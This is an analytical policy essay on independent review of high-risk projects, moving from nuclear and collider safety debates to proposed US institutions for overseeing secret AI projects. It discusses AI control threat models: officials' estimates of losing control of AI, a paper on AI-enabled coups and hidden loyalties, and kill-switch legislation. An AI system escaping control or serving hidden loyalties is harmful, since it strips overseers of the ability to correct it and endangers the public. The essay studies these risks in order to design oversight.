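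The public had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, and it might even be a safety issue if faster competitors would be more reckless. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second group of experts might have read it differently. The Drell panel also put its details in a classified section, which congressional committees with clearances could read, but no committee has a similar right to read what Anthropic removed.

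Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The October review partly answers these concerns, because METR bluntly criticised Anthropic's case at a time when Anthropic could have blocked it. But METR still lacks authority, since Anthropic invited it in and can ask it to leave. If METR had concluded that the risk was unacceptable, it could have said so but could not have stopped anything.

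### What officials fear

A survey released on 2 September found that dozens of current and former government officials saw at least a 10 per cent chance of humans losing control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*).

A 10 per cent chance is 10,000 times the government's limit on the probability of the worst class of radiation accident when launching a nuclear-powered spacecraft, and the harm would be far worse. The 10 per cent figure need not contradict METR's judgement, which covered only the models that Anthropic had in July. The officials were presumably thinking about systems that do not exist yet.

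The survey is weak evidence of the size of the risk. The "dozens" could be most of the respondents or a small minority. Officials who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, and someone can work at the Pentagon for years without learning how these models behave. An answer of 10 per cent also comes without a calculation that anyone could check, unlike the physicists' work on the atmosphere. The survey is better evidence of what officials believe. Some people who work for the institutions now making these decisions think the danger is far above anything the government would knowingly accept from a rocket.

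## Arguments for and against outside review

In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but found the company's argument inadequate. Until a disaster happens or fails to happen, people can judge the risk only by the argument. Part of the case for outside review is that such arguments fail more often than the tiny probabilities in them suggest. The other part concerns who has the right to accept a risk for other people.

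### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a proof that the air can't ignite leaves some risk, because the proof may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that also works when the safety argument puts the risk above zero:

**P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)**

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the safety argument is sound. A calculation can give only P(X|A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of a catastrophe if it does.

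Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, and there is a 1 per cent chance that their argument has a serious flaw. The total then depends mostly on how dangerous the test would be if the argument failed:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 11 in a million |
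| 1 in 100 | about 101 in a million |

At 1 in 1,000, more than 90 per cent of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the original calculation would hardly reduce the risk.

One per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals checked papers as closely as the leading ones do, they would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of medical papers, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. Castle Bravo's designers understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected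 metric ones.

The debate over a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, shows how long a flaw in a safety argument can persist, even when a project is neither secret nor military and outsiders can follow the argument. Some people feared that the collisions might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this kind of reasoning. Observers can exist only where a planet has survived, so they would see an intact planet even if most others had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

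The formula also has a weakness, because nobody knows what value to use for P(X|not A). If a critic chooses 1 in 100 and a defender chooses 1 in a million, their answers can differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The defender would have had the better case for Trinity, because the bomb fell so far short of the energy needed to ignite the air that most mistakes in the calculation would not have mattered.

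Reviewers can do more about the chance of a flaw. If a second, independent argument also has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. In the 1-in-1,000 row, that cuts the total from about 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. This calculation holds only if the arguments are independent, just as Sandia's two strong links had to fail independently. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, warns that the astronomical evidence about the Brookhaven collider depended on theoretical assumptions, so one wrong assumption could undermine both the theory and the evidence meant to support it.

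Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. That answer did not apply to Trinity, because Teller had proposed a mechanism. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same worry, known as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone invents a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any precaution. It argues that the worry hardly applies to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

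### Why insiders' mistakes may lean one way

Eric Johnson's legal study *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) gives reasons to expect insiders to miss a danger more often than they exaggerate one. One is moral hazard, in which a person gains from a risk that falls partly on others. Mike Mullane, a space shuttle astronaut, was supposed to sit near the escape hatch during re-entry, ready to help the crew bail out, but he stayed on the upper deck to enjoy the view until he collapsed under the growing forces. He shared the danger, but his choice also put the rest of the crew at higher risk. The physicists at the Trinity nuclear test would also have died if the air had ignited, which shows that they were sincere but not that they weighed the risk as everyone else would have.

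Agencies also seem to judge themselves more leniently than they judge others. According to Johnson, American regulators often act when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. The physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider for the laboratory calculated, on one set of assumptions, that the chance of destroying the Earth was no more than about 1 in 10,000, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". They had other, theoretical reasons to think the real risk was zero, and they withdrew the phrase after Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected. But by his account the government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the original version of the review, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

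Someone who doubts a project from inside may have a lot to lose. In 1957 Samuel Goudsmit, who ran Brookhaven's physics department, wrote that he had to keep people off its main accelerator if their "emotional build-up might be detrimental to the cooperative spirit", however good they were at physics. A secret project can impose a stronger sanction by withdrawing a doubter's clearance, which leaves them unable to discuss their reasons with anyone who could check them.

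War changes what people regard as caution. In 1939 Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and take precautions, while Enrico Fermi thought it was to play down the possibility. Both meanings are reasonable, but a scientist racing an enemy will be tempted to use whichever one lets the work continue.

Critics of a project can be biased too, and insiders under pressure can still be right. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the ignition check as admirably careful work during a wartime race. It quotes Bethe as saying he had not even thought about ignition while watching Trinity. His record deserves respect, and an insider's estimate should not be discarded because of possible bias, but people who want a different answer should be able to challenge it. Ord and colleagues propose pitting a red team against a "blue team"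 that tries to assess the risk objectively, with several rounds of mutual criticism. Neither team has to be unbiased if their biases differ and each can see the other's work.

### Consent and 6,900 expected deaths

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle who may accept it. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen credits the Chicago atomic scientists with the view that civilians should make the major decisions about a new technology, in an open democratic process. This view rests on the moral claim that people who might die in an experiment should have a say in it, which in a large country they can have only through representatives.

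Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Kent thinks Compton probably did say this, since he seems never to have corrected the published interview. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the limit allowed about 6,900 expected deaths.

About 140 million people, or 6 per cent of the world's population, lived in the United States. Americans accounted for about 420 of the roughly 6,900 expected deaths, and people elsewhere for the other 6,480. If Congress had debated Trinity and voted for it, it could have claimed to consent on behalf of Americans, but it had no authority to consent for anyone else. No conceivable arrangement for obtaining consent would have included Japan.

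This seriously limits the consent argument, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to fewer people. A vote would have given some of the people at risk a say, which they did not have in Compton and Oppenheimer's agreement. In peacetime a government can also consult other countries, as the Outer Space Treaty requires for some experiments.

Voters can't consent to a test they have never heard of, but they can debate in advance how much risk any project may impose, and cleared reviewers can then apply that limit to secret projects. Kent recommends agreeing on limits ahead of time and involving experts who have no stake in the experiment. The 2019 rules for nuclear-powered spacecraft do roughly this. Kent bases his own suggested limit on British guidelines on nuclear waste, which cap the annual chance of killing about five people at one in a million. Scaling this up to the whole population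 gives a limit of about one in a thousand trillion a year. Compton's reported limit for a single test was three billion times higher.

Some physicists reject this sort of arithmetic. One group had calculated that the chance of a disaster at Brookhaven was below 2 in 100 million, which for 6 billion people means up to 120 expected deaths. Its leader, Alvaro de Rujula, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent asks whether any government would approve a collider certain to kill 120 people. He concedes that his calculations leave out the benefits. A defender of Trinity could argue that ending the war sooner would save far more than 6,900 lives, though Kent would add that extinction also prevents every future life. An elected body may be no better than a physicist at answering such questions, but it has a stronger claim to decide them.

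### Five laboratories and one mistake

Decisions can be too risky even when everyone involved is honest and well informed. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases where any one of several groups can act alone, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

Suppose five laboratories in five countries can each run an experiment that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one runs it. If the five vote and follow the majority, the experiment goes ahead only if at least three make the mistake, which has a chance of about 6 per cent. These figures assume that the laboratories' errors are independent, and voting won't help if all five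 rely on the same faulty paper.

In March 1939 Szilard, Teller and Fermi met in New York to decide whether to publish evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two did not, and Ord recounts that Fermi gave way because "after all this was a democracy". The vote restrained Fermi but achieved very little, because the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had not agreed to it. His team published its results in March and April, and a week after the second article German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

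National review has the same weakness. Even if every country reviews its own projects carefully, the country with the most permissive reviewers still decides. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for agreements between countries or companies than for a stricter committee in one of them. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that limiting the vote to those able to act can bias it. A country that thought the hydrogen bomb was a mistake might never have built a laboratory capable of making one, and so would not get a vote.

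*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that sensible people would notice that nobody else had acted and wonder what the others knew. In one of its examples, 15 people each have a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a paper is dangerous. If they all reason this way, each person who thinks the paper is safe will publish it only about 15 per cent of the time. On those figures, a dangerous paper would still be published about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone followed their own judgement and less than 2 per cent if they took a majority vote.

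A stronger objection is that deferring to the group would also have stopped people who were right to act alone. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest counting the views of outsiders as well, which might have changed the result. They also accept that deferring to the group is a bad idea where people are already too reluctant to act alone, and people in a secret programme may well be too reluctant to report danger.

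Giving each reviewer a veto can block good projects. If any one of five reviewers can stop a project, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, they will block it about two times in three. That would be a bad system for ordinary experiments, but it is easier to defend when the danger is extinction, because a government can usually run a postponed test later.

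### Do outsiders know enough?

In 1987 an American appeals court ruled against people who said that radiation from nuclear tests had injured them, partly because a court would be "ill-equipped to evaluate the judgments concerning safety" that officials had made during the tests. Compton had similarly said that Hutchins was in no position to judge safety.

Sometimes there are hardly any outside experts to consult. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) examines CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. By CERN's own count, half the world's particle physicists go there for their research, and most of the others know those physicists or want to know them. When CERN set up a group in 2007 to assess whether its new collider might create a dangerous black hole, all five members came from its own theory division.

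Even so, outsiders have found faults. Percy Bridgman could not check the physics of an underwater bomb test, but he saw that the argument for it was weak. Kent got the claim of a comfortable margin withdrawn, and Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap that the collider's own experts had missed. Johnson adds that a judge needs no scientific training to notice that a safety study was hasty or that its writers had a stake in the answer. Other faults turn up only in a laboratory, as Sandia's charred circuit boards showed. The objection therefore rules out reviewers without technical staff. It is hardest to meet in a new field, as it was before Starfish Prime, when the few people with any knowledge of the subject all knew about equally little.

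American law gives judges little chance to review decisions about catastrophic risk. Johnson explains that people can sue the federal government for negligence only after the damage is done, which is too late if nobody survives, and that the law exempts decisions involving policy judgement. When protesters sued to stop the launch of the Cassini spacecraft, the court checked only whether NASA had considered the dangers, not whether it had judged them correctly.

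### Delay and leaks

Review takes time, and in a race a rival may use that time to get ahead. This is an argument against any review, however well designed, but its weight depends mainly on when the review starts. Almost three years passed between Teller's question about the atmosphere and the Trinity test, and a second team could have worked on the question throughout without delaying the bomb. The judges in the Cannikin case had a few hours, because the government had withheld the documents until the last week.

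Outsiders can also save a project time. According to Ord, the Americans spent two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would work, until British scientists corrected them. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor. Nobody corrected them, so they depended on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. The British were partners rather than safety reviewers, but a safety reviewer could also catch such a mistake.

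Claims about how close a rival is also need checking. Joseph Rotblat helped start the British bomb project because he feared a German one. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. If a rival really is weeks away from a decisive weapon, a government may reasonably cut a review short, but the people who want to do so should not be the only ones judging how close the rival is.

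The objection that outside review could cause leaks is harder to dismiss, because every additional reader might talk. A newspaper reported on the joint committee's secret session on nuclear weapons in Europe the morning after it was held in February 1960. But the most damaging leaks from the bomb project came from people who already had access. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed knowledge of how the plutonium bomb worked. John Cairncross, who passed on a summary of Britain's secret report on the bomb, better supports the objection because he was a civil servant, not one of the scientists.

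Suppose a project has 1,000 people who know its secrets, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 63.2 per cent. Adding ten reviewers with the same chance raises it to 63.6 per cent, while adding all 535 members of Congress raises it to 78 per cent. The risk of leaks is therefore a strong argument against telling a whole legislature, but a weak one against telling a small panel. Reviewers also may not need the most sensitive material. A physicist judging whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the air needed to know how much energy it would release, but not how to build it.

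*Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* accepts that compartmentation limits what any one spy can steal, but argues that it also shielded bad plans from criticism inside the American government. By 1960 the country's nuclear weapons had a total yield of up to 27,000 megatons. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, planned to use nearly all its weapons in a first strike. It could dismiss outside analysts because it did not share its intelligence with them. President Eisenhower learned that the plans were excessive but commissioned no study of their lasting environmental effects. The essay recommends that people with clearances debate such questions, which would expose plans to criticism while keeping them secret.

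### Politicians may want the risk

Legislative oversight does not always make dangerous projects more cautious, as many of its supporters hope it will. Senator McMahon and President Truman chose to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb against the advice of the scientists and most of the commissioners. Johnson expects such decisions to be common, because voters tend to ignore unfamiliar dangers and a politician will usually have left office before a remote risk does any harm.

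Outside review is meant to examine the risk, not to guarantee a refusal, so a decision to accept the risk does not count against it. Elected leaders who understand a danger and accept it are doing the job voters gave them, even when they choose badly. But McMahon also assured Truman that fallout was a minor matter, which was a question of fact. Sending the president a separate written estimate, from people who are not campaigning for either answer, would make it harder to confuse factual claims with political judgments. Politicians are also sometimes more cautious than the military. The joint committee, for example, pressed for locks on nuclear weapons in Europe while the Joint Chiefs resisted.

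### Captured reviewers and false comfort

Reviewers who work closely with a project for years may come to share its aims, as the joint committee did with the Atomic Energy Commission. This is a fault in how Congress set up the committee. Fixed terms and a second reviewer with different loyalties would help. Johnson prefers judges because they have no career in the field to protect, but they would need far more time than the Supreme Court had for Cannikin.

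False assurance is more troubling, because even an honest review can make people careless. In 2007 a magnet built by Fermilab, an American laboratory, for CERN's new collider exploded during a test. Fermilab's director wrote that staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed "some very simple balance of forces". The engineers had overlooked the fault in the design, and so had four reviews between 1998 and 2002. If each review had independently had a 90 per cent chance of finding the fault, the chance of all four missing it would have been 1 in 10,000. The reviewers probably made the same assumptions as the designers, so the last three reviews added much less safety than they seemed to.

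The conclusion of a review can also be settled before it starts. In 2010 John Ellis, a leading CERN theorist who had worked on one of its safety reports, called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", though he thought the community had a right to expect them. He may well have been right about the physics, but if reviewers would have approved the collider whatever they found, their approval was no evidence that it was safe. Officials who rely on a review should therefore ask what result would have led the reviewers to object, and whether they have ever objected to anything. The Drell panel would pass that test, because it told Congress it could not say whether the W88 warhead met modern safety standards.

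## Proposed institutions for secret AI projects

Most of the AI proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give more people a right to hear about dangerous work, but very few would let anyone outside the executive branch stop a secret project run by the government. Older institutions offer some stronger models of oversight, and their failures show what a new law would have to fix.

### A joint committee for AI

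In November the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposed a special committee drawn from both houses of Congress in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The Center worries mainly about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, and thinks the threat is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, made a similar proposal on 7 December, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. She also called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). In a post that day, Slotkin (2026) asked for a committee with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". No committee can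 pass a law alone, so she presumably means the power to write bills and send them to both houses, which the atomic committee had. Select committees often lack this power and must persuade other committees to act on their findings.

Congress can create a joint committee by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. But the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy owed much of its influence to a law that required agencies to keep it "fully and currently informed", and President Trump could veto a similar law. For AI, the law would also have to require companies to keep the committee informed, because they hold most of the information.

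Neither committee existed in early December. Democrats had won both houses but would not take control until January. Three House members were meanwhile starting an AI safety caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. A caucus is an informal group and cannot demand documents.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, objects that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and pay for politicians' campaigns. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. He would rather rely on a president and cabinet secretaries, but companies can lobby them too. A better reason to doubt congressional oversight is that the atomic committee came to promote the technology it oversaw. Slotkin is more hopeful, arguing that the country has already limited one dangerous new technology and can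 do so again.

A committee would also need staff who understand the systems. Without such staff, members would have to ask the companies and agencies under review to explain their own work. Congress had an in-house technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it closed in 1995 under Speaker Newt Gingrich. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding it.

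### What the 2026 defence act created

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year, so members try to attach AI rules to it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) examines the act for the 2026 fiscal year, which created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee inside the Pentagon. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most of the other members are senior department officials. The committee must write a policy for limiting the risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most intellectual tasks. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends on 31 December that year.

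The law gives the committee no staff or budget and requires it to meet only once every three months. It was due to be set up by 1 April, but by 30 June there was no public sign that it existed. Basumallik and colleagues fear that busy officials will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write an adequate report and avoid the difficult disagreements. But they also point out that similar committees have spurred the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous weapons, and that even one persistent member of Congress could keep this one going. Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee in March.

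Even with good attendance, it would not be an outside reviewer, because its members run the department whose risks they are supposed to limit. Their superior, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, also wrote in a strategy memo of 9 January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He accepted that risk for the whole department before anyone had estimated it for a particular system.

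The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, but Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few. Systems used only for research or testing are exempt. The department must also tell the defence committees within 30 days after waiving its usual review of an autonomous weapon. Intelligence agencies must track the safety of their own AI systems, according to Lawfare.

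### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next act on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law and add detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

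Some Democrats wanted further restrictions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, and other bills had more specific protections against domestic surveillance. The testing office may struggle to do the extra work, because the Pentagon had proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version left much more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update its own policy.

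Detailed rules can quickly become obsolete, which is a fair argument for the House approach. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write strict rules that expire after a year or two, so that it would have to revisit them. In October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

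The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reports that both houses published versions that day. The Senate's June rules are not binding until both houses pass the same text and it becomes law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also has a section changing the advisory role of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances who study technical problems for the government. A group like this could supply reviewers for secret AI projects if asked.

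### Bills aimed at companies

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and bar them from deploying a system unless they did. The bill had not become law by mid-June 2026. At that time, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one of the AI measures it followed as enacted, a law on intimate images posted without consent.

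Mandatory testing is a much stronger check than the voluntary framework the White House agreed on with companies in August. Opponents of strict AI rules say they would slow American companies and help China. Supporters can answer that the public wants limits. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert quoted by Newsweek, sees support in both parties for required independent testing. A ban on deployment would not prevent the harm a model can do while only its developer is using it.

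Two other bills, both introduced in the summer of 2026, deal more directly with that period. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such an order. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would track how well companies' systems can do AI research. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides, one of its sponsors, says the government has no reliable way to do this now. Neither bill had become law by early December.

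These bills assume that a company is taking the risk and the government is checking it. They would do much less if the Pentagon or an intelligence agency built the system.

### If the government runs the project

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill asks the Energy Department to consider options including nationalization if AI far beyond human ability seems likely. A government project would have an official chain of command and could probably protect its secrets better than a company can. But the same officials might then build the system, use it and judge whether it was safe. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict over nuclear reactors until Congress gave regulation to a separate agency. A law creating a national AI project could separate safety regulation from development and use from the start.

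*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could make it easier to seize power, a danger that the atomic bomb did not pose to the same degree. A leader attempting this usually needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Someone who controls AI systems that can replace those people needs far fewer of them. The paper recommends checking systems for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to advanced AI, so that no small group has sole access. Wider access makes theft more likely, but it would also give a legislature or court tools closer in strength to those of the project it oversees. No American law implements this design.

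### Designs from older practice

A stronger version of Kennedy's 1963 rule would require an independent risk estimate before the president approved any dangerous project, including the secret ones that Kennedy left to his national security adviser to review. The main objection is that the president may want the project more than anyone else does. Supporters can reply that at least one elected official would have to accept the risk in writing and could not later claim ignorance.

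A technical board with security clearances could work like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, with inspectors at the AI project and a legal right to its files. The nuclear board can only advise, and by 2026 it had lost nearly all its members. Congress could prevent such vacancies on an AI board by letting members serve until their successors arrive. It could also let the board delay a dangerous step for a fixed period, such as 60 days, without giving it a permanent veto.

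For covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight people: the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. This is fast and makes leaks less likely, but the eight may be unable to judge what they hear. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the programme, much less endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. Allowing each leader one cleared technical adviser would let only eight more people into the secret.

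Protected reporting channels help when managers don't pass a warning on. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern. The channel still worked because the inspector general also knew about the complaint and told the committees it existed, and they soon obtained it.

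Ord's suggestions for the Manhattan Project, a separate cleared team and a red team, would also suit a secret AI project. The separate team is more likely to catch a mistake in the risk calculation, while the red team can look for dangers that the calculation omits. Both teams would compete with the project for scarce specialists. If the teams and the project's staff all trained in the same few laboratories, they may also overlook the same problems. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a company can give an outside team access to its secrets, though Anthropic invited METR.

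A red team should send its report to at least one person who does not run the project, because even excellent findings are useless if the only person who receives them does not act on them. In 1941 Britain sent the United States its report on how to build an atomic bomb, and Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed it without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to travel to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

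### The designs compared

The rows on the 2027 rules and the company bills describe proposals. The joint committee appears with the powers of the 1946 original.

| Design | Who sits | What they may see | What triggers review | Power | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee | Members of both houses, with expert staff | All relevant files | A legal duty to inform, or its own inquiry | Question and delay; forbid only through a law or funding | Both houses |
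| AI Futures Steering Committee | Senior Pentagon officials | The department's AI work | Meetings every three months | Advise | Defence secretary; one report to Congress |
| Senate's 2027 rules | Pentagon testers and senior officials | Military AI and autonomous weapons | Development and use | Withhold approval | Defence secretary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department evaluators | Developers' systems | Plans to deploy | Forbid deployment | Energy secretary |
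| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security officials | Companies' incident reports | A model judged too dangerous | Slow or stop | President |
| Presidential approval | President, advised by independent scientists | The agency's evaluation and a separate one | Possible serious harm | Forbid | Voters |
| Cleared safety board | Independent experts | Sites, staff and files | Continuous inspection | Advise, or delay if Congress allows it | President and Congress |
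| Notice to eight leaders | Leaders of Congress | What officials tell them | President's decision to inform | Object in private | Their own houses |
| Protected channel | Inspector general | The complaint and its evidence | A staff member's report | Pass it on | Agency head and Congress |
| Separate team and red team | Cleared scientists outside the project | The full safety argument | A dangerous step ahead | Advise | Whoever appoints them |

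### One chance in a thousand

Suppose 60 people on a classified Pentagon project are building an AI system to defend military networks without constant supervision. The system is due to go live on 1 June 2027, and on 1 March the project's safety staff put the chance of losing control of it at one in a thousand. They would also have to estimate how much harm that would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would mean eight million expected deaths, but if losing control meant a week of broken networks, many officials would reasonably accept the risk.

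Under the rules in force in December 2026, the project's leader might not have to tell anyone outside the Pentagon. The defence committees would have received notice when the project began, but the law does not require a report on its dangers. The system has too few users to count as major, and it might not count as an autonomous weapon because it is defensive. President Carter's 1977 directive on dangerous experiments might require the president's approval, if it is still in force and officials regard switching on an AI system as a large experiment.

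The steering committee would hear of the estimate only if someone put it on the agenda, and it might not meet again until the end of May. The committee could not stop the project, but the deputy secretary who helps lead the committee could do so through his own office. If the Senate's rules covered this system, the Pentagon's reviewers could refuse it before June. The incident repository would not record the estimate, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The two company bills would probably not apply.

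A joint committee with the 1946 powers would probably hear in March. Its staff could question the safety team in a closed session, and its members could ask the defence secretary to wait. If he refused, Congress could force a delay only by passing a law or cutting off the money, and it would be unlikely to do either within three months against the president's wishes. The committee would be much stronger if the law also imposed a waiting period, as it did for some atomic decisions from 1951. The eight leaders might hear just as early, but only if the president chose to tell them, and they could do no more than object.

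If the project's leader hid the estimate, an engineer could complain to an inspector general on 2 March. Under the timetable for complaints by intelligence staff, the committees should receive the complaint by 23 March. The 1998 law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so the engineer would have a stronger case reporting that managers had hidden the estimate than arguing that a one-in-a-thousand risk was too high.

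A safety board with an inspector on site might know within days. It could not publish anything about a secret project, but it could send the defence secretary a formal recommendation. If it also had the power to delay the launch, it could postpone it until the end of July.

That would leave time for a separate team to make its own estimate. Suppose the president trusts both teams equally and averages their answers. If the separate team estimates the risk at one in 100,000, the average is about one in 2,000. If it estimates one in 20, the average is about one in 39. A lower second estimate can at most halve the original figure, but a higher one can multiply it many times. This is partly a result of averaging, and officials should find out why the teams disagree before relying on the average. Still, it shows why a leader who wants to proceed may prefer not to request a second estimate.

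The president would see both estimates and the red team's objections, and could forbid the launch the same day. A one-in-a-thousand risk is 100 times the government's limit for the worst class of accident with a nuclear-powered spacecraft. A president might still accept that risk if an enemy was about to cripple American networks, but would have to do so knowingly.

### Whether such a project should be secret at all

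Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, rejects the assumption in most of these designs that the project will be secret. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that secrecy would leave too few experts working on how to keep control of the system, and would let a small group make decisions that affect everyone. In 2001, James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the germ weapons treaty, made a similar argument about secret biological research.

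A government could disclose that a secret AI project exists, the greatest risk it is allowed to take, who makes its decisions, and why they believe the staff can keep control, while still keeping the system itself secret. Rivals and criminals would read whatever the project published. That is a persuasive reason to withhold the model, the methods used to train it and the weaknesses of its safeguards, but a much weaker reason to withhold the other information.

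Disclosing even a bare risk estimate could do harm. If a rival government learned that American officials were willing to run a one-in-a-thousand risk, it might conclude that the system was extremely valuable and hurry to build its own. Or it might become more willing to negotiate, since its own people would share the danger. Which reaction is more likely depends on the rival and on whether the two governments are already talking, so a rule of always keeping the estimate secret would sometimes be more dangerous than disclosing it.
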